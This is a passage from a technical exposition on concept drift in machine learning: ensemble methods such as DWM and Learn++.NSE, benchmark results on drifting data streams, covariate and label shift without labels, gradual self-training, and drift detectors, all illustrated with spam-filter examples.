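Since 0.5^7 is about 0.008, a member that starts with the same weight as the leader is deleted once it has made seven more mistakes than the leader. On noisy streams, DWM can run steps 2 to 4 every few rounds instead of every round, so that a few unlucky errors do not cause many deletions.

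Kolter and Maloof tested DWM on the three successive concepts that Schlimmer and Granger had used for STAGGER, with 40 examples of each. By the end of each concept, DWM was nearly as accurate as a learner restarted exactly when the concept changed. On 26 datasets without drift, it did no worse overall than a single model. They proved a bound for AddExp, a closely related algorithm that gives each new member a fixed fraction of the ensemble's total weight, but not for DWM itself.

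Learn++.NSE never deletes anything. Elwell and Polikar (2011), in *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, designed it for data that arrive in batches. It trains one new member on each batch and then tests all members, old and new, on that batch. A member with error rate ε receives a vote of about ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for an error of 10 per cent, 0.4 for 40 per cent and zero for 50 per cent. If an old member does worse than 50 per cent, its vote is also zero, but the member stays in the ensemble and can regain its vote later. (The full method averages each member's errors over several batches, with more weight on recent ones, and penalises a member more for mistakes on examples that the existing ensemble also got wrong.)

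Adaptive Random Forest replaces failing members one at a time. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees that differ because each is trained on its own random selection of examples and features. In the adaptive version, every tree has its own drift detector with two thresholds. When a tree's errors pass the lower threshold, the method starts training a replacement in the background. The replacement takes over only if the errors also pass the higher threshold. A false warning therefore uses some computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and a new tree has already had some training when it starts to vote.

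### A sudden change and the return of an old concept

Suppose an ensemble contains three spam filters, A, B and C. Filter A learned from last December's parcel scams, B from a campaign of fake invoices, and C from a mixture of other mail. Mail arrives in batches, and the ensemble weights each filter's vote with the Learn++.NSE formula, using only that filter's error on the previous batch. For simplicity, the ensemble adds no new filters.

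| Batch | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C | Votes of A, B, C | Error of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel scams | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2.2, 0.4, 0 | 10% |
| Invoices, first batch | 60% | 20% | 45% | 2.2, 0.4, 0 | 60% |
| Invoices, second batch | 60% | 20% | 45% | 0, 1.4, 0.2 | 20% |
| Parcel scams return, first batch | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0, 1.4, 0.2 | 40% |
| Parcel scams return, second batch | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2.2, 0.4, 0 | 10% |

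In each row, one filter has more votes than the other two together, so the ensemble makes the same mistakes as that filter. The ensemble detects each change only after doing badly on one batch. Once that batch's labels arrive, it can use the right filter, which is already fully trained.

On the same mail, DWM would instead delete B during the first spell of parcel scams, because B makes 30 more mistakes than A in every 100 messages and so falls seven mistakes behind after about 23. When the invoices arrive, DWM has to train a new member from scratch. Once this member's error has fallen to 20 per cent, it makes 40 fewer mistakes than A in every 100 messages, and DWM deletes A about 18 messages later, unless A has by then learned the new campaign itself. In either case, the filter for parcel scams is gone when they return.

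Keeping old models helps only if old concepts come back. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes that storing and reusing old models can save a great deal of retraining when drift is recurring. On a stream that never repeats, old models take up memory and can dilute the ensemble's vote. Learn++.NSE keeps one model per batch, so after 300 batches it tests 300 models on every new batch. Elwell and Polikar consider this overhead modest and advise against deleting any models.

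They also describe Learn++.NSE as making no assumptions about the nature or rate of drift. This is true in that the algorithm will run on any sequence of batches, but the two-futures argument shows that it cannot predict accurately on all of them. Elwell and Polikar observe that it tracks slow drift better than fast drift, and that an environment that varies too much from one moment to the next cannot be learned.

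### Does recent accuracy predict the next round?

In the example, the ensemble fails in the first batch after each change because it relies on the previous batch, which came from before the change. Gao, Fan and Han (2007), in *On Appropriate Assumptions to Mine Data Streams*, argue that most methods share this weakness because they assume that the latest labelled data come from nearly the same distribution as the next data. Their counterexample is a widely used record of network connections, in which the share of intrusions fluctuates constantly. Among connections with one particular feature value, none were intrusions in one period, but about 70 per cent were in a later one.

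They propose the weaker assumption that a model trained on past data does better on the next data than random guessing or always predicting the same label. They recommend giving every ensemble member an equal vote, because they show that equal weights are on average the closest to the ideal ones when nobody knows which member will be best. They also prove that the average of the members' predicted probabilities has an expected squared error no larger than that of a member picked at random.

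The second result holds for any stream, but a random member is an easy standard to match. The first result depends on the strong assumption that a member's recent record does not help predict its future performance. We can use the three filters to see when each assumption helps. Suppose the two campaigns take turns, each lasting the same number of batches. If the filters' mistakes are independent, a simple majority vote has an error of 25 per cent on parcel scams and 37 per cent on invoices, or about 31 per cent on average.

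| Length of each campaign | Votes set by last batch | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 50% | 31% |
| 2 batches | 32.5% | 31% |
| 3 batches | 27% | 31% |
| 10 batches | 18.5% | 31% |

Weighting by recent accuracy is worth it here once a concept lasts three batches. If the concept changes every batch, the weights always favour the wrong filter. Smaller batches would shorten the delay but also make each filter's measured error less reliable.

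### Twenty-two methods on eleven streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues took their 11 streams from a public repository. The tasks include predicting whether electricity prices will rise, identifying insects from sensor readings and recognising people by their typing. The streams range in length from 1,600 examples to 581,012 for Forest Covertype. Each method predicted every label before learning from it, so the scores are prequential accuracies.

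Gower-Winter and colleagues tested methods including simple classifiers with and without drift detectors, Adaptive Random Forest, and Aggregated Mondrian Forest, an online forest without drift detection. They also tested three versions of an ordinary random forest. The first was frozen after training on the first 100 examples. The second was retrained at regular intervals on only the latest block of data, and the third at the same intervals on all data so far. A block had 5,000 examples for Forest Covertype, 500 for the two insect streams and 50 for the others.

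The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Last label" is a baseline that predicts the previous label. The final column is for Adaptive Random Forest when it received new labels only as often as the ordinary forests did.

| Stream | Last label | Frozen forest | Latest block | All past data | Adaptive Random Forest | Same, updated rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8 | 62.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 88.3 | 81.1 |
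| Forest Covertype | 91.4 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 89.4 | 69.7 |
| Insects-Abrupt | 25.0 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| Insects-Incremental | 15.9 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| Keystroke | 6.7 | 51.9 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 77.0 |
| Luxembourg | 48.0 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 93.7 |
| MIRS | 49.8 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
| NOAA Weather | 68.1 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
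| Ozone | 90.2 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Rialto | 0.0 | 14.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 72.8 | 63.3 |
| Yoga | 48.7 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 79.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 |

Adaptive Random Forest had the best median rank across the streams, at 2. Aggregated Mondrian Forest and the ordinary forest retrained on all past data both had a median rank of 3, and the forest retrained on the latest block had 4. The best pairing of a simple classifier with a drift detector had a median rank of 9, so the choice of classifier mattered more than how it handled drift. Replacing failing trees did not clearly help, since Adaptive Random Forest beat Aggregated Mondrian Forest on six streams and lost to it on five.

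The online forests learned from each label as soon as it arrived, whereas the ordinary ones waited for the next retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran the two online forests with the same waiting times. On every stream, one of the two ordinary forests was then the most accurate of the four. The one retrained on all past data won on eight streams, and the one retrained on the latest block won on Electricity and both insect streams. Some margins were small, such as 0.4 points on Ozone. Nobody could have known beforehand which ordinary forest would win on a given stream.

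### What the last label reveals

On Forest Covertype, repeating the last label was right 91.4 per cent of the time, and none of the other 21 methods did better. This baseline ignores the inputs and succeeds because labels close together in the stream tend to be related (autocorrelation). Its success rate implies that a label persists for about 12 examples in a row on average.

If labels were independent draws from one distribution, repeating the last label could not, on average, beat always guessing the most common one. Guessing the most common label so far scored only 56.6 per cent on Forest Covertype and 57.4 per cent on Electricity, where repeating the last label scored 84.8 per cent. Autocorrelation can also make repeats rare. On Rialto, which has ten classes, the last-label baseline scored 0.0 per cent, so the same label almost never occurs twice in a row.

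Autocorrelation can make forgetting look like successful adaptation. On Forest Covertype, a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are independent within each class, had an accuracy of 56.6 per cent when it learned from the whole stream. When Gower-Winter and colleagues reset it after every 60 examples, its accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent. A classifier trained on a few dozen examples, most of which share one label, can do well by predicting that label, so the gain need not mean that the older examples had become misleading.

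The experiment with rarer updates supports this second explanation. When Adaptive Random Forest had to wait up to 5,000 examples for new labels, its accuracy on Forest Covertype fell from 89.4 to 69.7 per cent, so much of its earlier accuracy must have come from very recent labels. The ordinary forest did slightly better with all past data than with only the latest 5,000 examples, so old data did no visible harm.

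The same run of labels can also count as drift. If one kind of tree covers the next 12 examples, an observer can say that the distribution of labels has changed for a while, or that it is fixed and successive labels depend on one another. Read and Žliobaitė use Electricity as an example of obvious dependence over time. With only one recorded sequence, the data often fit both descriptions. The difference matters for prediction mainly because dependence on the last label is useful only if that label arrives before the next prediction.

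A method can also have high accuracy despite having learned little. On Ozone, always guessing the most common label scored 92.3 per cent, the same as Adaptive Random Forest. Cohen's kappa corrects for such guessing, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 100 for perfect agreement. Adaptive Random Forest had a kappa of 3.9 on Ozone, while repeating the last label had 29.2, the highest of all 22 methods.

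### Do old data mislead?

Sliding windows and forgetting factors assume that old data eventually do more harm than good. But the forest retrained on all past data beat the one retrained on the latest block on 8 of the 11 streams, including Yoga, where it led by 16 percentage points.

The classifier is part of the explanation. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and learns a separate answer for each. If only the inputs have moved (virtual drift), old examples lie in regions that no longer matter much and don't affect the answers elsewhere. This agrees with the earlier result of Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues that virtual drift alone never makes it necessary to discard a decision tree's old data. Under real drift, old and new labels conflict, but keeping the old examples can still reduce the statistical error by more than it increases the drift error.

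The comparison also puts forgetting at a disadvantage, because the latest block held only 50 examples for most streams, and on Yoga each example has 426 features. The result shows that training on all the data usually works better than training on the last 50 examples. A window of 500 or 2,000 might have beaten both, but the benchmark did not include one for these streams. It also left out DWM and Learn++.NSE, so it does not measure the value of storing old models.

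A learner clearly does need updating on some streams. On Insects-Incremental, the frozen forest scored 19.3 per cent, while the one retrained on the latest block scored 58.4. The frozen forest had seen only 100 examples, but this is unlikely to be the main reason it failed, because a forest frozen in the same way scored 55.8 per cent on Insects-Abrupt, which has the same number of classes and features. Training on all past data instead of the latest 500 examples lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on Insects-Incremental and 6.6 on Insects-Abrupt. Even so, on Insects-Incremental the forest trained on all past data scored far closer to the best result than to the frozen forest, so most of the benefit of retraining there came from adding new data and only a little from removing old data.

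Retraining on everything takes a lot of computation, though. On Rialto, the forest retrained about 1,600 times, each time on a longer history, so it processed roughly 68 million examples in total for a stream of 82,250. An online forest needs to process each example only once. Whether this matters depends on the application. Read and Žliobaitė, who informally surveyed contacts in banking, energy and medicine, complain that research papers often exaggerate the scarcity of memory and computing power and treat storing past data as taboo.

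### How far the comparison can be trusted

Small choices in the set-up can change the scores by more than the gap between the leading methods. In the main comparison, the ordinary forests guessed the most common label until their first training. Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried giving these forests initial data to train on and leaving those data out of the score. With this change, the accuracy of the forest trained on all past data rose from 82.3 to 91.6 per cent on Keystroke, and its median rank improved from 3 to 1. The researchers ran every method with its default settings, which may suit some methods better than others.

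Five of the 11 streams have fewer than 5,000 examples, which is little for a method designed to run indefinitely. Read and Žliobaitė similarly complain that many test sets in stream research are decades old, have few features and are at best small snapshots of a real stream. For most of them, nobody knows when or how the distribution changed, so a method's accuracy can't show whether it succeeded by handling drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and argue that drift detection itself is ill-posed.

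Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by creating the drift themselves. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) turned five ordinary datasets into streams by grouping similar examples into clusters and changing the distribution cluster by cluster. It compared six strategies, including a frozen model, regular retraining on a sliding window, and retraining only when the ADWIN detector signalled drift. The sliding window was often the most accurate but needed the most computing and labels. Monitoring each cluster separately, and retraining only where errors rose, reduced the retraining effort by up to 75 per cent with competitive accuracy.

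The experimenters introduced the drift themselves, so it is known to be present, but they also chose its form, and confining the changes to clusters favours a method that monitors clusters. None of the six strategies retrained on all past data, so the experiment shows that retraining helps under this kind of drift, but not whether discarding the old data helped too.

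## What must be assumed when labels are late or missing?

The learners so far received the true label soon after each prediction. Without labels, a learner sees only new inputs, which are not enough to determine how often its model is wrong. It must therefore assume some link between the old labels and the unseen ones. For example, it could assume that the rule relating inputs to labels stays fixed, that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, or that each change is small enough for the current model to label most new inputs correctly.

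Late labels are a milder problem than missing ones. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback. Bounded drift still gives a guarantee when labels are late, but a weaker one. If the newest label is D rounds old and the distribution moves by at most Δ per round, a classifier's measured error can differ from its current error by up to DΔ. In the earlier mailbox that changes by at most 1 per cent a day, a 30-day delay means the measured error can be off by as much as 30 percentage points, and a 100-day delay leaves no guarantee.

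### The same flags with different error rates

Suppose that 10 per cent of the messages in a mailbox are spam, and a filter flags every message that contains a link. Links appear in 90 per cent of the spam and 10 per cent of the legitimate mail, so the filter flags 18 per cent of all messages and classifies 90 per cent of them correctly. Later, when no labels are available, the share of flagged messages rises to 34 per cent. The table gives three possible explanations, as counts per 1,000 messages.

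| | Spam flagged | Spam missed | Legitimate flagged | Legitimate passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% |
| More spam | 270 | 30 | 70 | 630 | 90% |
| More links, same rule | 170 | 8 | 170 | 652 | 82% |
| More links in legitimate mail only | 90 | 10 | 250 | 650 | 74% |

If only the share of spam changed, it rose from 10 to 30 per cent, and the filter is as accurate as before. If the share of spam stayed at 10 per cent and legitimate senders began using more links, the filter now flags 28 per cent of legitimate messages, and its accuracy is 74 per cent. If a message with a link is still as likely to be spam as before, the filter's accuracy is 82 per cent.

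The filter uses only the link, so its unlabelled data are identical in all three cases, and no number of extra unlabelled messages would distinguish them. But the right response depends on which case holds. If there is more spam, 79 per cent of flagged messages are spam, and the filter should keep flagging them. If legitimate senders use more links, only 26 per cent are spam, and a filter that flags nothing would be right 90 per cent of the time. Without any assumptions, the filter's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

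Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose we know the old joint distribution and the new input distribution exactly. We can then work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy if and only if our assumptions leave just one possible new rule. If two rules remain possible, we can choose a classifier that, wherever they differ, predicts a label more likely under the first rule than under the second. Its accuracy is higher if the first rule holds, but the unlabelled data cannot show which one does.

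Estimating the accuracy of any given classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier, and no single method of estimating accuracy can work under every kind of change. (For one particular classifier, a weaker assumption can be enough.)

### Covariate shift: the rule stays fixed

Covariate shift is another name for pure virtual drift. The old labels are still valid, but the old data contain the wrong mixture of inputs. Importance weighting corrects the mixture by giving each old example the weight

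w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

A classifier's new error is then the weighted average of its old mistakes. In the example, messages with a link get a weight of 0.34/0.18, or 1.89, and those without one get 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. The old mistakes were legitimate messages with a link (9 per cent of the mail) and spam without one (1 per cent). The new error is 1.89 · 9 + 0.80 · 1, or about 17.8 per cent, which matches the 82 per cent accuracy in the table.

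A learner can estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs and use those weights to train a new classifier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, point out that this helps mainly when the model is too simple to learn the rule everywhere, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.

Importance weighting requires overlap: every input that can occur now must also have been possible before. Zhang and colleagues assume that the weights never exceed some fixed number. For an input that could not occur in the old data, the weight is infinite and no old label is relevant. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of how far the rule has changed is undefined for such inputs, because the old distribution does not determine what their labels would have been.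 Their alternative pairs old inputs with nearby new ones and compares the labels within each pair, which requires labels from both periods.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a fixed rule guarantees little by itself when a learner has labelled examples from an old distribution and only unlabelled inputs from a new one. Suppose spam scores have four decimals, every old score ends in an odd digit, every new score ends in an even digit, and all the old messages were legitimate. If the scores are otherwise evenly spread, no interval's probability differs between the two periods by more than 1 in 5,000, so any threshold filter would flag almost the same share of messages in both. But because no score occurs in both periods, the new messages could be all legitimate or all spam under a fixed rule. Every learner therefore has an error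 of at least one half in one of the two cases, as in the two-futures argument.

They used constructions like this to prove two impossibility theorems:

- **A fixed rule and similar inputs are not enough.** This holds for any class of finite VC dimension if there are infinitely many possible inputs. "Similar" here means that the label-free version of discrepancy is small.
- **A fixed rule and one classifier that does well in both periods are not enough.** This holds for classes that contain nested filters, as thresholds and linear filters do.

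In both cases, for any learner and any sample size, there is a labeling rule under which the learner's error is at least one half with probability at least one half. Ordinary training on the old data works if the inputs are similar in both periods and some classifier does well in both. Assuming that the labeling rule stays fixed adds nothing to these two assumptions. But whether such a classifier exists depends on labels the learner never sees.

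Formal overlap would not solve the problem in practice. If every even score had a tiny probability in the old mail, the learner would still need an enormous sample to see many of them. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that even under very strong assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples needed grows without limit with the number of possible inputs.

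Importance weighting can also do great harm if the rule changes. In another example from Ben-David and colleagues, with numbers added here, old scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Messages are spam between 0.7 and 0.9 and legitimate everywhere else. The best threshold filter flags everything above 0.7, so it is wrong only on the tenth of messages that score above 0.9. All the new messages score above 0.9. If the rule is fixed, they are all legitimate, so the old filter is always wrong and a filter trained with importance weights is always right. If spammers have taken over that range, the results are reversed, even though the learner has the same data in both cases.

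If the rule is fixed and the overlap is good, missing labels add little error. Zhang and colleagues study a stream that supplies one unlabelled input per round as the input distribution changes. Their method runs several estimators of the weights, each using a different length of history, and combines them. If V is the total change in the input distribution over T rounds and the learner starts with N labelled examples, the average excess error is at most about (V/T)^(1/3) + 1/√N. For V = 10, T = 10,000 and N = 10,000, these terms are 10 and 1 per cent, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues report that receiving labels after each prediction could hardly improve this rate.

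### Label shift: each class keeps its appearance

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of each class, while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate it with medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. In a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. The distribution of inputs changes, and so does the rule P(Y | X), since a fever is now more likely to mean flu. Terminology varies here too, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the fixed P(X | Y) as an absence of concept drift.

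Under this assumption, we can solve for the new share of spam, q. The filter flags 90 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail, so

0.34 = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which gives q = 0.24/0.8 = 0.3.

With more classes, a confusion matrix replaces the numbers 0.9 and 0.1. It records how often the classifier predicts each label for each true class. Lipton and colleagues invert this matrix to get the new class shares. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, but the matrix must be invertible. A filter that flags half of the spam and half of the legitimate mail gives no information about q. A filter that flags 52 and 48 per cent is nearly as bad, because an error of 1 point in the measured share of flags changes the estimate of q by 25 points, compared with 1.25 points for the filter in the example.

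The learner can then correct its predictions without retraining. It multiplies each predicted class probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if a more detailed filter gave a message a 40 per cent chance of being spam when 10 per cent of all mail was spam, the corrected chance is 72 per cent when spam rises to 30 per cent of mail.

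The method fails if the messages within a class start to look different. If legitimate senders have started to use more links, the method still estimates 30 per cent spam and 90 per cent accuracy, when the true figures are 10 and 74 per cent. The correction then makes the filter flag even more legitimate mail. This error can sometimes be detected. If the share of flagged messages fell to 5 per cent, q would be negative, so label shift could not be the explanation. But a share of 34 per cent gives a possible value of q, so the error would go unnoticed.

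On a stream, class shares can change every round. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) gave a method that uses no labels from the stream and has dynamic regret of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is now the total change in the class shares. In *Online Label Shift* (2023), Baby, Garg and colleagues reached the same order for any kind of classifier, including decision trees and neural networks, and proved that this order is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

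Their method turns every unlabelled message into a rough estimate of the share of spam. In the example, a flagged message counts as (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 and an unflagged one as (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. Neither number is a possible share, but the estimates average exactly 0.3 when 34 per cent of messages are flagged. The method then averages these estimates over stretches in which the share seems to have changed little, much as an adaptive window does. It does not need to know V in advance, and in experiments it often improved accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent.

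Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, estimate the class shares by repeated updates instead of inverting a matrix. The basic procedure starts from the old share of spam, uses it to compute each message's probability of being spam, takes the average as the new share, and repeats. In the example, the successive estimates are 10, 17.8, 24.0 and 27.4 per cent, approaching 30. Hu and Barria add a prior distribution over the class shares, which the method adjusts as it runs, and a version that updates after each input. On two large sets of images, their estimates of the class shares were up to 40 per cent closer to the truth than those of earlier methods by one measure, and up to 12 per cent closer for the online version. But they created the test data by changing only the class shares, so the experiments do not measure how often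 real streams change in only that way.

### Gradual shift: a model labels its own training data

A third approach allows both the rule and the appearance of each class to change, as long as they change in small steps. In self-training, a model labels new inputs, and a new model trains on those labels. Gradual self-training repeats this for each batch. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) defines the classifier for batch t as the one in the hypothesis class that best fits the previous classifier's labels for that batch.

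Suppose legitimate messages score between 0 and 40, spam scores between 60 and 100, and the threshold is 50. Every month all scores rise by 8 points. After one month, legitimate mail reaches 48 and spam starts at 68, so the old threshold still labels every message correctly. Retraining the filter on these labels moves the threshold to 58, the middle of the new gap. Repeating this every month brings the threshold to 90 after five months, still with no mistakes, whereas the original threshold would flag three quarters of the legitimate mail. But if scores rose by 16 points in a single month, the filter would mislabel 15 per cent of legitimate messages and then train on those mistakes.

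Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a guarantee under three main assumptions. At every step, some linear classifier must separate the classes well, with a margin around its boundary. Within each class, no input may move further than that margin in one step. The proportion of each class must stay the same, so label shift is not allowed.

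Even then, errors can grow quickly. If the current model mislabels a fraction *e* of a batch, the next model may disagree with those labels on another fraction *e*, so its error can reach 2*e*. The bound at least doubles with every step, and an initial loss of 0.1 per cent can give a bound above 50 per cent after eight steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss grows exponentially. But the error stays at zero if the initial classifier is perfect, the classes remain separable and there are unlimited unlabelled data.

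Their experiments went much better than the worst case. One used images of handwritten digits, with labels only for those rotated by 0 to 5 degrees. The unlabelled images were rotated progressively further, and the model was tested on images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. In another, the model predicted gender from American school portraits. It had labels for 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935 and was tested on photographs from 1969 to 1973. A third used artificial data from two moving clusters. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

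| Method | Moving clusters | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final inputs only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled inputs together | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The intermediate inputs helped most when the model used them in order, and the kind of small step also mattered. In another test with digits, each batch replaced a further twentieth of the upright images with fully rotated ones, instead of rotating every image a little. Each step was small in total variation distance, but the replaced images jumped by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.0 per cent for self-training on the final images alone. A small drift rate Δ is therefore not enough for gradual self-training, although it was enough for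 a sliding window with labels.

Self-training also needs something to make the model change, because the current model already fits the labels it generates perfectly. Kumar and colleagues found that regularisation, which penalises or disrupts an overly exact fit, does this. In a separate set of runs on the rotating digits, accuracy was 83.8 per cent with regularisation and 45.8 per cent without it.

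### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Many methods estimate a deployed model's accuracy without new labels, and each assumes that something has stayed the same. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that uses the model's confidence. It chooses a confidence level so that the share of old labelled examples below it equals the model's error on those examples, then estimates the new error as the share of new inputs below that level. For a spam filter, if 10 per cent of old messages and 16 per cent of new ones fall below the level, the estimated error has risen from 10 to 16 per cent. In tests on images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But if spammers write messages that the filter confidently passes, the estimated error can fall while the true error rises.

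Leest and colleagues tested what happens when a method assumes the wrong kind of change. Their model predicted which customers of a music streaming service would cancel. In one scenario, customers had become less active. In another, a database failure recorded zero activity for a random half of customers, whose behaviour had not changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of departing customers the model finds and the share of its warnings that are right.

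| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that recorded activity means the same as before. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one and reuses its label, which assumes that the records changed but the outcomes did not. Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but did worse than assuming that nothing had changed when it was false.

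Leest and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the data pipeline. Engineers can then reproduce known faults on old labelled data and use importance weights to account for the remaining change in customers. This generally improved the estimates on real datasets with simulated faults, but it depends on the monitoring detecting the faults that matter.

Other recent methods make different assumptions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) assumes covariate shift for image classifiers. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's outputs with the class shares in its training data, and most of its estimates of the error rate were within 0.1 of the true value. The old class shares are a suitable reference when only legitimate mail gains links, but they would be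 misleading if spam became more common.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) tries a range of possible class shares and, for each one, reweights the old data to match both that share and the new inputs. In the example with links, such weights can match the 34 per cent exactly for any share of spam, so we can't tell from the fit alone which share is right.

### Causes as a guide to what stays fixed

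Knowing whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs can help in choosing an assumption. If the inputs cause the label, as when a machine's temperature and load determine whether it fails, the inputs can change while their effect on the label stays the same, which suggests covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, label shift is more plausible. Spam is closer to the disease example, since a sender decides to send spam and then chooses the words. But spammers also change how they write, and then neither assumption holds.

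Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, developed this idea with structural causal models, in which a separate mechanism generates each variable from its direct causes and some noise. Drift is then a change in one or more mechanisms, and the others stay fixed. They distinguish five kinds:

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
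| Exogenous | A variable with no causes in the model | How variables affect one another |
| Endogenous | How some variable depends on its causes | The label's dependence on its direct causes, if the label's own mechanism is unchanged |
| Target | How the label depends on its causes | The inputs, if the label affects none of them |
| Confounder | A common cause of an input and the label | The causal effect of the input at each level of the common cause |
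| Structural | Which variables affect which | Mechanisms whose causes are the same as before |

Target drift is the hardest case for a learner without labels, because the inputs may not change at all. *Model adaptation and unsupervised learning with non-stationary batch data* (Das, Lade and Srinivasan, 2020) explicitly excludes this case by assuming that the inputs change whenever the rule does. That assumption is still not enough to identify the new rule, since the inputs changed in every case of the example with links.

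Confounder drift shows why it matters which variables the learner can observe. Suppose a treatment has no effect, 90 per cent of mild cases and 40 per cent of severe cases recover, and doctors treat 20 per cent of mild cases and 80 per cent of severe ones. When half of all cases are severe, 50 per cent of treated patients recover. When only a fifth are severe, 65 per cent do. If the data record only who received treatment, the relationship between treatment and recovery changes, although only the frequency of severe cases has changed. If the data also record severity, the same change is covariate shift, and importance weighting can handle it.

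Barboza and colleagues also discuss the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that most changes affect only a few mechanisms. If it is true, a learner can keep most of its model and update the rest. But this requires knowing the causal graph or inferring it under further assumptions, and if a confounder is hidden, observational data alone cannot show that the causal effect has stayed the same.

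### Replacing an assumption with a few labels

A small random sample of new labels can show how accurate a model still is, which no amount of unlabelled data can. In the example with links, 400 labelled messages would measure the filter's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, which is usually enough to tell 90, 82 and 74 per cent apart.

More detailed guarantees need more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction sets that must reach their coverage target for each class separately. It constructs two new distributions with the same unlabelled inputs but different correct thresholds for the sets. A method without new labels can cover every class in both cases only by making its sets larger than necessary in one of them.

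For ten classes, 90 per cent coverage and 95 per cent confidence, their method needs at least 57 labelled examples of each class before it can set any finite threshold. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. If one class makes up only 1 per cent of the stream, finding 57 examples of it takes about 5,700 randomly chosen labels on average.

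## Can drift be detected from the data?

With enough independent data, a detector can find any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. But no detector can reliably tell whether the rule linking inputs to labels has changed unless it assumes something about the rule or the inputs. Detection also takes time. For example, a small rise in a filter's error rate can take thousands of labelled examples to detect.

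### How detectors work

Most detectors either monitor a model's error rate or compare two stretches of the stream. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p, which is the fraction of mistakes since its last reset, and the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/t) after t examples. It also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It warns when p + s reaches p_min + 2 · s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3 · s_min.

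DDM reacts more slowly the longer a concept has lasted, because it averages new mistakes with a longer record. Suppose a filter's error rate jumps from 10 to 50 per cent, and mistakes arrive at exactly these rates. DDM takes about 50 messages to signal drift if the jump comes after 1,000 messages, but about 475 if it comes after 100,000. RDDM, a later version described in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, detects changes earlier because it discards old examples.

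The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far the errors exceed their running average plus a small tolerance. It signals drift when this total rises a set amount above its lowest point, so a small but lasting increase in the errors eventually triggers it.

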